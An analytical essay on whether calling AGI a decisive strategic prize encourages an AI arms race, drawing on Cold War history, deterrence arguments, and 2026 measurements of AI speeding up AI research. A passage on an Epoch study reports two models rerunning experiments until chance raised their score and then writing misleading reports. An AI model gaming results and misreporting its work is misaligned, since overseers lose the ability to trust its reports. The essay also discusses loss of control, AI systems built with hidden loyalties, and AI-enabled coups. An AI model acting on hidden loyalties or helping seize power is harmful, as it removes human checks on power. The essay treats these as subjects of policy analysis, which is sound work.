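In the late 1950s, many American experts believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to strike back. The Soviet Union could then have started a nuclear war or used the threat of one as blackmail.

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November, the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts for President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. Ellsberg, who joined RAND soon afterwards, worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

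An earlier "bomber gap" had followed the same pattern. The table gives Belfield's figures for both.

| Weapon | What Americans estimated | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | 30 M-4s in 1956, and only 93 ever built | More than 2,500 bombers |
| ICBMs, about 1961 | Several hundred, with thousands to follow | 4 | About 40 |

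Both comparisons are slightly oversimplified. The bomber figures omit a second Soviet long-range bomber, the Tu-95. The figure of four missiles comes from Ellsberg's memoir, whereas the declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers, which is still a small fraction of several hundred.

Ellsberg thought the new number also made it hard to believe that Soviet leaders were set on conquering the world, since the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to.

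Belfield thinks the fear brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. His timeline suggests a smaller effect on development, since it lists a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report. The report came too late to have started the missile program, though it may well have led the government to build more missiles faster.

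Others besides the experts contributed to the mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Air Force and the CIA produced the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy disagreed and were overruled. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap to attack the Republicans in the 1960 election, and it is still unclear whether he believed it existed. RAND's analysts supplied detailed studies of a danger that other people had their own reasons to exaggerate. AI companies similarly have their own reasons to exaggerate the danger from China.

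Secrecy then helped the error persist. The government classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, so most people who had worked on the problem couldn't see it. In October 1961, the Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric finally made clear in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

Correcting the record also carried risks. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days before Gilpatric's speech, and the Soviet leadership took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield suggests that it contributed to the largest nuclear test in history nine days later, and perhaps to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The link to the test is weak, because Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech.

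### The plan to control atomic energy

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb tried to prevent the arms race that followed. In July 1945, Szilárd and 69 other scientists signed a petition warning that if rival powers had these weapons without control, cities everywhere would be in constant danger of sudden annihilation. Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

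A year later, the American government itself made a similar argument. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* opens with his words: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activities and inspected the rest. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. By the end of 1946, the talks had effectively failed.

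Belfield blames both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, emphasize the international system instead. They argue that officials who work in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" a threat to humanity, treating it as a permanent condition to live with rather than a problem to solve by a deadline.

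Matthew Rendall, who later co-wrote the paper on the three risks of an AI race, examines the same failure in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). In a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall attributes the failure partly to timing. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the bomb, and giving it up had become hard. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it.

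Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a president who served for eight years would have about a 92% chance of leaving office before it failed, but the chance of failure over a century would be 63%. Each generation of leaders gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later generations.

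A warning can convince people that a danger is real and still change very little. Surveys during and since the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them. Yet few named nuclear war among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they felt unable to do anything about it.

Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI if the danger continues after the first powerful systems arrive. Building each new model might look like a small risk for a large reward, so stopping would never seem urgent.

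In 1949, scientists again urged restraint when Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other senior advisers strongly opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them, and most of the scientists went on working for the program. This time there was a real rival, because the Soviet Union was also working on a hydrogen bomb.

These failures show how hard it is to stop an arms race by warning that everyone is in danger. But in 1946 the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust it to disarm later. No country has superintelligence yet, and none can be sure of getting it first. An agreement not to build it would require both sides to give up the chance of having it, which may be easier than getting one side to give up a weapon it already has.

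### Ten threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied when such warnings succeed. He looked at ten cases in which someone with standing had described a danger as a threat to all humanity, and asked whether the great powers had responded strongly enough.

| At least partly successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|
| The ozone hole | International control of atomic energy |
| Nuclear winter | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
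| Biological weapons | Global warming |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | The climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

Sears looked most closely at atomic control, biological weapons and AI. According to his abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, warnings fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Officials then treat the danger as a reason to strengthen their own country, and the great powers can't agree on joint measures.

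He named three conditions that decide which fear prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Researchers can affect leaders' beliefs but have little control over the balance of power. A tense rivalry could also cause both the national framing and the refusal to cooperate, in which case better wording wouldn't have saved the agreement.

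The great powers gave up little in all four successes, which Sears's theory doesn't emphasize. Manufacturers found substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. President Nixon still had a nuclear arsenal when he ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. Atomic control, by contrast, would have taken away the most powerful weapon in the world.

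If the results depended on how much states had to give up, describing AGI as a decisive prize does harm by making restraint look like a much bigger sacrifice. That would make AI more like atomic energy in 1946 than the ozone hole. This supports the critics, though the description would have the same effect if it were true.

Scholars disagree about which attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity have succeeded. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Belfield would, however, count the limits on missile defenses that the two superpowers agreed to. Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that no such attempt has succeeded so far for nuclear weapons or climate change.

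Successful arms control can also weaken over time. A June 2026 article on The Loop, a political science blog, described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as alive but under strain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, according to The Point's *AUKUS, alliances and a world sliding back toward nuclear brinkmanship* (2026).

The ten cases in Sears's study also overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, and global warming and the climate emergency are the same problem at different times. Another case is AI itself, which can't serve as evidence about what will happen to AI. Most importantly, somebody issued a warning in every case, so the study has no examples of what happens when experts keep quiet. It therefore can't show that warnings cause races, though it can help explain which warnings work.

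### Warnings that drew attention to a weapon

In "Information Hazards" (2011), Bostrom described a more direct way for a warning to backfire, which he called an attention hazard. In an attention hazard, facts that are already public become more dangerous when someone points out that they matter.

His example is a 1999 memo by the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, later found on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological program, which never produced a usable weapon. The memo is unusually good evidence because Zawahiri acted on the warning and said so in private.

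Western warnings may have prompted Japan to start its biological weapons program. A reader of Belfield's essay points to the claim that the Japanese saw Westerners writing about the danger of such weapons and the need to ban them, and took this as a sign that Western countries already had programs. Japan went on to test biological weapons on a large scale in China.

Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program in the 1970s. Belfield writes that Soviet leaders believed the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat on the new treaty, though the United States had destroyed its weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Soviet leaders false information about a secret American program. Others stress ambitious scientists and military officials who wanted money for modern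 biology. Belfield also says that the program's size gave it powerful supporters, who influenced how leaders saw the threat.

If Garthoff is right, the cause was a deliberate lie about a rival's program, which is quite different from a public warning about a technology. If scientists and officials wanted their own program anyway, the fear of America was partly an excuse. Neither explanation gives much reason to blame people who warned about biological weapons.

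AGI also differs from the weapons in Zawahiri's memo, which interested him because they were cheap and easy to make. Frontier AI needs enormous data centers. An attention hazard also shrinks once the idea is widely known. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have given someone the idea of a decisive prize in 2014, but by 2026 the president of the United States was using the word in speeches. Researchers have probably already done most of whatever harm they could do by drawing attention to the idea.

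### Checking whether there is a race

Belfield's main lesson is that experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He worries that people who now warn about AI races will later decide that a rival has, say, more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and call for a crash program themselves. He also advises them to be suspicious of secrecy and to remember that such programs can't succeed without scientists.

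He suggests checking whether top researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. Governments can also track where advanced chips go, how much a rival spends and what its officials say in private. He credits CSET with weakening some of Washington's race rhetoric by publishing data on chips and talent. CSET's former staff, however, also played a role in the chip controls.

The two main stories don't show that such mistakes are common. Readers pointed out that Belfield had chosen cases that fit his argument, and he agreed that he couldn't say whether governments more often race by mistake or fail to race when they should. He wanted a memorable example of something that can happen. Case selection is a general problem. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* calls the bomb one of the most famous and well-studied examples of its kind, which is partly why it appears in so many arguments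 about AI.

Belfield also mentions counterexamples. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The fears behind the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War may have been fairly accurate.

Checking a rival's abilities is also harder with AI. Satellites could photograph missile sites, but a photograph of a data center doesn't reveal what the models inside can do. Rendall and colleagues add that even tests of AI are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Missy Cummings, an AI expert whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and others might then spend heavily to match abilities that don't exist. So a race based on a false belief is probably easier to start with AI than it was with missiles, and the belief is probably harder to disprove.

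In 2022, Belfield described an AGI sprint as a national project costing about 0.4% of economic output, or roughly $84 billion a year. American companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers without any such project. Measured by spending, the sprint has begun, but private investors are paying for it and much of the money goes toward products that people already use.

Commercial spending on AI is poor evidence that a government is racing for dominance, so officials could easily mistake an ordinary boom for a hostile program. Roosevelt or Eisenhower could have ended a crash program by cutting its budget, but a president today who learned that China wasn't racing would still have to persuade or compel American companies to slow down.

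## Whether the decisive prize is real

The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb overestimated Germany's progress, but they were right that such a powerful weapon could be built. Governments could likewise be wrong about whether a rival is racing to AGI, whether AGI is a decisive prize, or both.

The harm from describing AGI as a decisive prize depends on what governments believe. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a government might attack because it feared AI would soon let a rival destroy its nuclear weapons, even if AI could never make that possible.

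Judging whether researchers should stop describing AGI as a decisive prize requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is that a lead in AI can become decisive. A government that never hears the idea loses little if no lead can, but otherwise it may have no agreement or defense ready when a rival, or a company at home, gains power that nobody can take back.

### How a lead could become decisive

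The best-known route is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable AI does more research work, the extra work increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI.

The loop speeds up only if the three stages together are strong enough. Suppose each new generation of AI does 50% more research work than the last, but total research effort rises by only 25% because experiments also need scarce chips. Generations then arrive faster and faster if each takes 20% more effort to develop than the one before, but more and more slowly if each takes 30% more, even though AI is doing most of the research.

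The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in 2016 that a decisive advantage might not need a fast takeoff. Forethought has also explored whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would produce half of the world's output after about five years and 90% after about fourteen. This wouldn't take a single decisive breakthrough, but everyone else would have to go without the same technology for fourteen years, which seems unlikely unless the leader can stop them from getting it.

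On either route, the leader still has to turn its advantage into power over others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual reasoning that AGI would automate most labor, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would bring military superiority.

### Nuclear weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, disputes the last step. North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a much richer country could build a much larger army and conquer a poor one. Now a state that can destroy a few of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are.

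To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. The operation would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it all under real conditions. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would work only about 37% of the time. The threatened state could also add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States could put some in Lake Superior and Russia some in Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb delivered another way.

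Fearon's argument is strong as an account of what a cautious leader would do. A president would have to risk losing several cities on an untested plan, and would find it hard to check an AI's assurance that the plan would work.

Fearon's argument is weaker against capabilities that nobody has thought of yet. He admits that AI able to control people's minds on a large scale would defeat it, though he considers this fanciful. He also objects that if we assume AGI can do anything physics allows, no sensible policy is left. Even racing wouldn't make sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. That is a good objection to racing, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would lack such abilities.

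His argument also has a limited scope. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help an early user take territory from them. Nuclear weapons can't protect people from a takeover by their own government or a domestic company, which is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman see in winning the race.

### Copying, sabotage and slow armies

A rival that stays close behind the leader in AI may not need nuclear weapons to avoid being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may improve gradually, with no single step that makes its owner dominant. A country whose AI is at level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which is hard to keep.

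Catching up may be easier than moving the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model. A follower can also steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A few months of work probably wouldn't get them to level four or five.

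If theft failed, a desperate rival could still attack the leader's data centers, as Katzke and Futerman warn. And if people lost control of the leading AI, no country would have the advantage.

Copying has limits too. A follower can learn from a model's answers only if it can use the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies keep stronger models for themselves. A rival that stole one of those models would still need enough chips to run many copies of it, so theft helps rich rivals more than poor ones, and chip controls make theft less useful.

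Armies also take time to adopt new technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that AI would quickly bring military dominance. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm. Somebody would still have to build factories, organize production and train units to use the drones, and people with conflicting interests would have to make thousands of small decisions along the way.

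The same delays would slow a rival trying to build defenses. But a nuclear power already has its weapons, so it could wait longer than a leader that needed a whole new arsenal. Delays protect countries without nuclear weapons much less, especially if AI can eventually run the factories too.

### What racing needs besides a prize

Even a real prize wouldn't be enough to justify racing. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the case for racing rests on four assumptions:

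1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country or company is already racing or is likely to start.

Describing AGI as a decisive prize directly supports only the second of these assumptions, just as it directly supports only one of Mateusz's four claims. The fourth assumption proved false in the case of the German bomb, and the evidence about China's government doesn't establish it.

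Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if all four were true, racing would be a mistake because racing makes several different catastrophes more likely. Safety researchers might learn to make AGI do what its developers intend, but that wouldn't stop the owner from misusing it, a frightened rival from starting a war, or people from gradually handing over power to AI because their competitors were doing so.

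Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help. But if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also work by detecting danger, which helps little if pressure from the race keeps the developer from stopping.

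They summarize their case with a set of payoffs. At first, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, a country that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. A better argument is that some of the dangers the paper lists exist even when only one country races, so the payoff for racing alone should probably be below 3. Restraint would then be the better choice against a restrained rival.

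### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The first assumption, that AGI is possible soon, has become much easier to believe. After its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

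The main measure in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

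In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused that. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but its staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't, most of which remains secret.

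Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the company had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended IPO filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

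Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found much weaker results a month earlier. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave two leading models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After Epoch adjusted for slower training, the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. The other, Claude Fable 5, achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports.

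Two newer models that probably knew the human method still failed to match it fully. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and they tested only one invention. Their results are also compatible with METR's, because AI can double a laboratory's speed by writing code and running experiments for human researchers even if it can't invent good methods alone.

It is less clear whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a chip shortage would prevent AI from accelerating research, because progress has already doubled in speed without hitting that limit. The shortage could still matter later. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

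### Why speed doesn't settle dominance

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but dominance depends on how a leader compares with its rivals. Suppose the leader doubles its speed and a rival six months behind does the same. The rival stays six months behind, but that gap now represents a year's worth of progress at the old rate. If the rival keeps its old speed, the gap grows every year by another year's worth of progress at the old rate. The first case might produce a decisive advantage if the acceleration continued, and the second would do so much sooner.

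So far, leads among American AI companies have been short. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI overtook its competitors after it sped up in 2024, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead after a speed-up of its own. This is some evidence against lasting dominance, though a stronger feedback loop could change the pattern. The pattern also may not hold between states, which have armies, because these leads were between companies in one country.

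The measurements also cover well-specified tasks, mostly on computers, so they don't show how quickly AI could find hidden submarines or reorganize a weapons factory. The evidence from 2026 makes it more likely that governments will soon have to deal with AGI, but it is little help in judging whether the first to get it could defeat a nuclear power.

### What is lost in each case

If the prize is real and governments believe it is, they at least understand what is at stake and might agree on limits. The main danger is that they race instead, and lose control of AI or fight a war to stop whichever country is ahead.

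If the prize is real but governments ignore it, they feel less pressure to race. But companies may keep improving their models for commercial reasons until one company, or a government that takes it over, is too far ahead to stop.

If the prize isn't real but governments believe in it, they take the same risks for nothing. They may also be slow to notice their mistake. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about a vague and distant future attract money and make regulation look obsolete because nobody can check them yet. His doubts about AGI's technical feasibility look weaker after the past year's progress. But promises of dominance are hard to check in the way he describes, since a government that hasn't won yet can always conclude that it needs to go faster.

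Even if the prize isn't real and governments don't believe in it, AI can still do great harm. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using it to make biological weapons or spread distrust. The United States and China share an interest in keeping such people from making biological weapons, and would find it easier to cooperate if neither was trying to dominate the other.

| | Governments adopt the framing | Governments don't adopt it |
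|---|---|---|
| **The prize is real** | A race that ends in loss of control or war | Lasting dominance by a leader that nobody prepared for |
| **The prize isn't real** | Needless danger, weaker rules and lost cooperation | Ordinary harms from AI, such as misuse by small groups |

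## The case for speaking openly about decisive advantage

People who defend writing about decisive advantage mostly worry that governments will hear about it too late. They argue that if a company or a country could gain power that nobody can take back, somebody has to say so while there is still time to prevent it.

### Preparation takes years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until there is a superintelligence that does what people want. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But somebody might use AI to seize a government before such a superintelligence exists to help prevent it, and would then control the later, better systems too.

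Many remedies are also slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve terms of several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. The people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may therefore still be in charge when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. (His brother Robert later wrote that if they had really had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.)

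One remedy is an agreement to divide the world's resources, but it works only if it is made while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has 20%. Having all the world's resources is worth 100 points to either country, and having none is worth 0. Either would be enormously rich under any split, so let 80% of the resources be worth 97 points and 20% be worth 80. An agreement to divide everything 80–20 then gives the United States 97 points instead of an expected 80, and China 80 instead of an expected 20, so both should sign. Once the United States has won, however, it would lose 3 points by keeping its promise and gain nothing.

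MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, though they think AI might help. The made-up numbers are also based on the assumption that governments want wealth. A government that mainly wants to be safe from its rival wouldn't value a fifth of the resources so highly if the rival had the other four-fifths.

Still, governments can't agree to divide a prize that nobody has described to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that leaders who knew how much wealth was coming might care less about getting a slightly bigger share. That is a hopeful guess, and Trump's remarks about winning don't support it.

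Working through the future in detail can also turn up remedies that nobody had considered. "AI 2027" is a 2025 scenario in which the United States and China race toward superintelligence, and its authors played war games while writing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, described one of these games to Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Some players had their AI systems build reliable lie detectors, so that each country could ask the other's leaders every day whether they knew of any cheating on a treaty. The president in the game then used the lie detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

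Critics can reply that a government warned five years in advance could spend that time building data centers as well as negotiating treaties, and that it can build data centers without a rival's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest that if the United States and its allies first got well ahead of everyone else, they could afford to slow an intelligence explosion down. They would like the leader to keep that lead by agreement, in return for a promise to share the benefits. An official in a hurry could easily pursue the lead and postpone the agreement.

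### Silence would leave the subject to hawks

If officials will hear that AGI could confer a decisive advantage whatever researchers do, researchers' silence mainly removes from the discussion the people who would also mention loss of control. Defenders of speaking openly have made this argument only in scattered remarks, so the full version given here is partly a reconstruction. It needs three premises: officials will reach the idea anyway, the people left to explain it will omit the danger, and researchers who take part can change what officials do.

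Hendrycks and Khoja support the first premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), pointing out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it even when the stakes are low. They say many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. Kokotajlo similarly told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he expects governments eventually to see another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence. He also said people at AI companies already talk about building superintelligence before China and then beating China.

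The second premise is plausible because executives and contractors have reasons to talk about the race and few reasons to dwell on losing control. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo also noticed that once one company starts an intelligence explosion, the companies a few months behind have a new reason to demand regulation. If independent researchers had said nothing until then, officials would hear the warnings mainly from losing competitors and could reasonably discount them.

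Hendrycks's work is the best example of the third premise. He explained its timing in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He expected more decision-makers to join what Eric Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", which holds that very powerful AI may arrive this decade. When they asked what to do, he wanted there to be "at least something lying around" besides the plan for a new Manhattan Project, which he considered extremely escalatory. In AI Frontiers, Katzke and Futerman have also taken their case against racing to readers who care about American power (*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*).

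The third premise is the weakest. American officials have already repeated the claim that AGI is a decisive prize while leaving out the warning that came with it. When that happens, researchers lend their authority to the half of the message that hawks wanted, which makes the hawks more convincing than they would have been alone.

The first premise also doesn't specify when officials would reach the idea, since Kokotajlo's "eventually" could mean a short or a long delay. If they would have reached it on their own three years later, speaking now could add as much as three years of racing, along with three years to prepare.

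Futerman objects to the choice between staying silent and presenting AGI as a matter of national survival, because there are other options. In replies to readers of the essay on Aschenbrenner, Futerman said the most common mistake was to conclude that national securitization must be best because an international agreement would be unstable. Governments could also leave AI to ordinary politics, manage it as a risk, or treat it as a danger to humanity without signing an agreement. One reader, who expected Trump to return to office, replied that only national-security officials might have enough influence with Republicans. That would be a reason to talk to those officials, but researchers can do so without telling them that the country must win.

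Another reader in the same discussion reported that "Situational Awareness" had moved them strongly toward national security as the most promising route, and that Futerman's reply had left them "a little chastened". One person's account shows very little about officials, but it suggests that such essays can change minds and that readers don't necessarily keep the first framing they meet.

### Warning the public about a seizure of power

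A defender can also want to reach the public rather than generals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group might use AI to take over a country. They identify three risk factors:

- AI workers might be loyal only to the head of a government or company. Today, soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but obedient AI systems would remove that check.
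- Somebody might build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people then rely on.
- A few people might have exclusive access to the AI most useful for a coup.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI might surpass the best people at designing weapons, political strategy and persuasion within a few years, and that a tiny group might control how it is built and used.

The public may have trouble noticing when a company is gaining a decisive advantage. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says the software feedback loop is the most politically destabilizing. People can see a new data center and protest it, but better algorithms can run on chips a company already has. The company might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them. A few hundred or a few thousand people could then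 control an enormously powerful technology that almost nobody else knew about.

Warning people early also makes it easier to agree on limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans would now accept that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain such control, those people will have more reason to resist limits.

Of the defenders' arguments, this one depends least on the race with China, because the danger it describes is domestic. A voter can understand that AI might give someone unlimited power without concluding that the right country has to get it first. The warning could conceivably give somebody the idea of staging a coup (an attention hazard), but the idea is not new, since OpenAI's founders were already worrying about an AGI dictatorship in 2017.

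The remedy could still go wrong if a government that feared a company's power took the company over, because that would leave even fewer people to resist an abuse by the government. A warning about seizures of power therefore has to cover presidents as well as chief executives.

Davidson's views also show that someone can worry about coups and still want to win the AI race. Gultasli asked him whether describing AI as a geopolitical race could become one of the greatest dangers by encouraging secrecy and deregulation. Davidson agreed and called race dynamics a major risk, but he also said it was extremely important for democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. He didn't think it was time to pause yet, but he wanted an agreement with China ready for when it was.

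### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, goes further than the other defenses of speaking openly, because its main proposal works only if rival governments take seriously the possibility that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage.

Suppose one state is about a year away from superintelligence. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

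Saboteurs could begin with spying and covert attacks that spoil a training run, then disable the power plant that supplies a data center, and bomb the data center only as a last resort. To contain such a conflict, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, let one another see into their data centers, and build those centers far from cities. An attack on a power plant that supplies both a data center and a city would also cut off the city's electricity.

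Hendrycks told Frazier that he didn't want American laboratories to try to keep out all Chinese spies. He said the effort would take years, drive away many researchers and make the standoff less stable, because China could no longer see what the laboratories were doing. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. Both men start from the premise that AGI is a decisive prize, so that premise alone doesn't determine whether a country should close its laboratories to its rival.

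Deterrence depends on what each side expects. A government that thinks of superintelligence as just another product won't threaten to sabotage it, and won't see why anyone else would. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. If Chinese leaders still don't expect AGI soon, someone would have to persuade them before MAIM could work.

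Persuading states that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has two opposite effects. It makes rivals' threats of sabotage more believable, since they have more to fear, but it also makes the project more tempting. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 points to the state that builds it, stopping early is worth 0, and the state loses 20 points of wasted effort if rivals sabotage the project. The state will stop only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%. If superintelligence is worth 400 points, the chance has to be above 95%.

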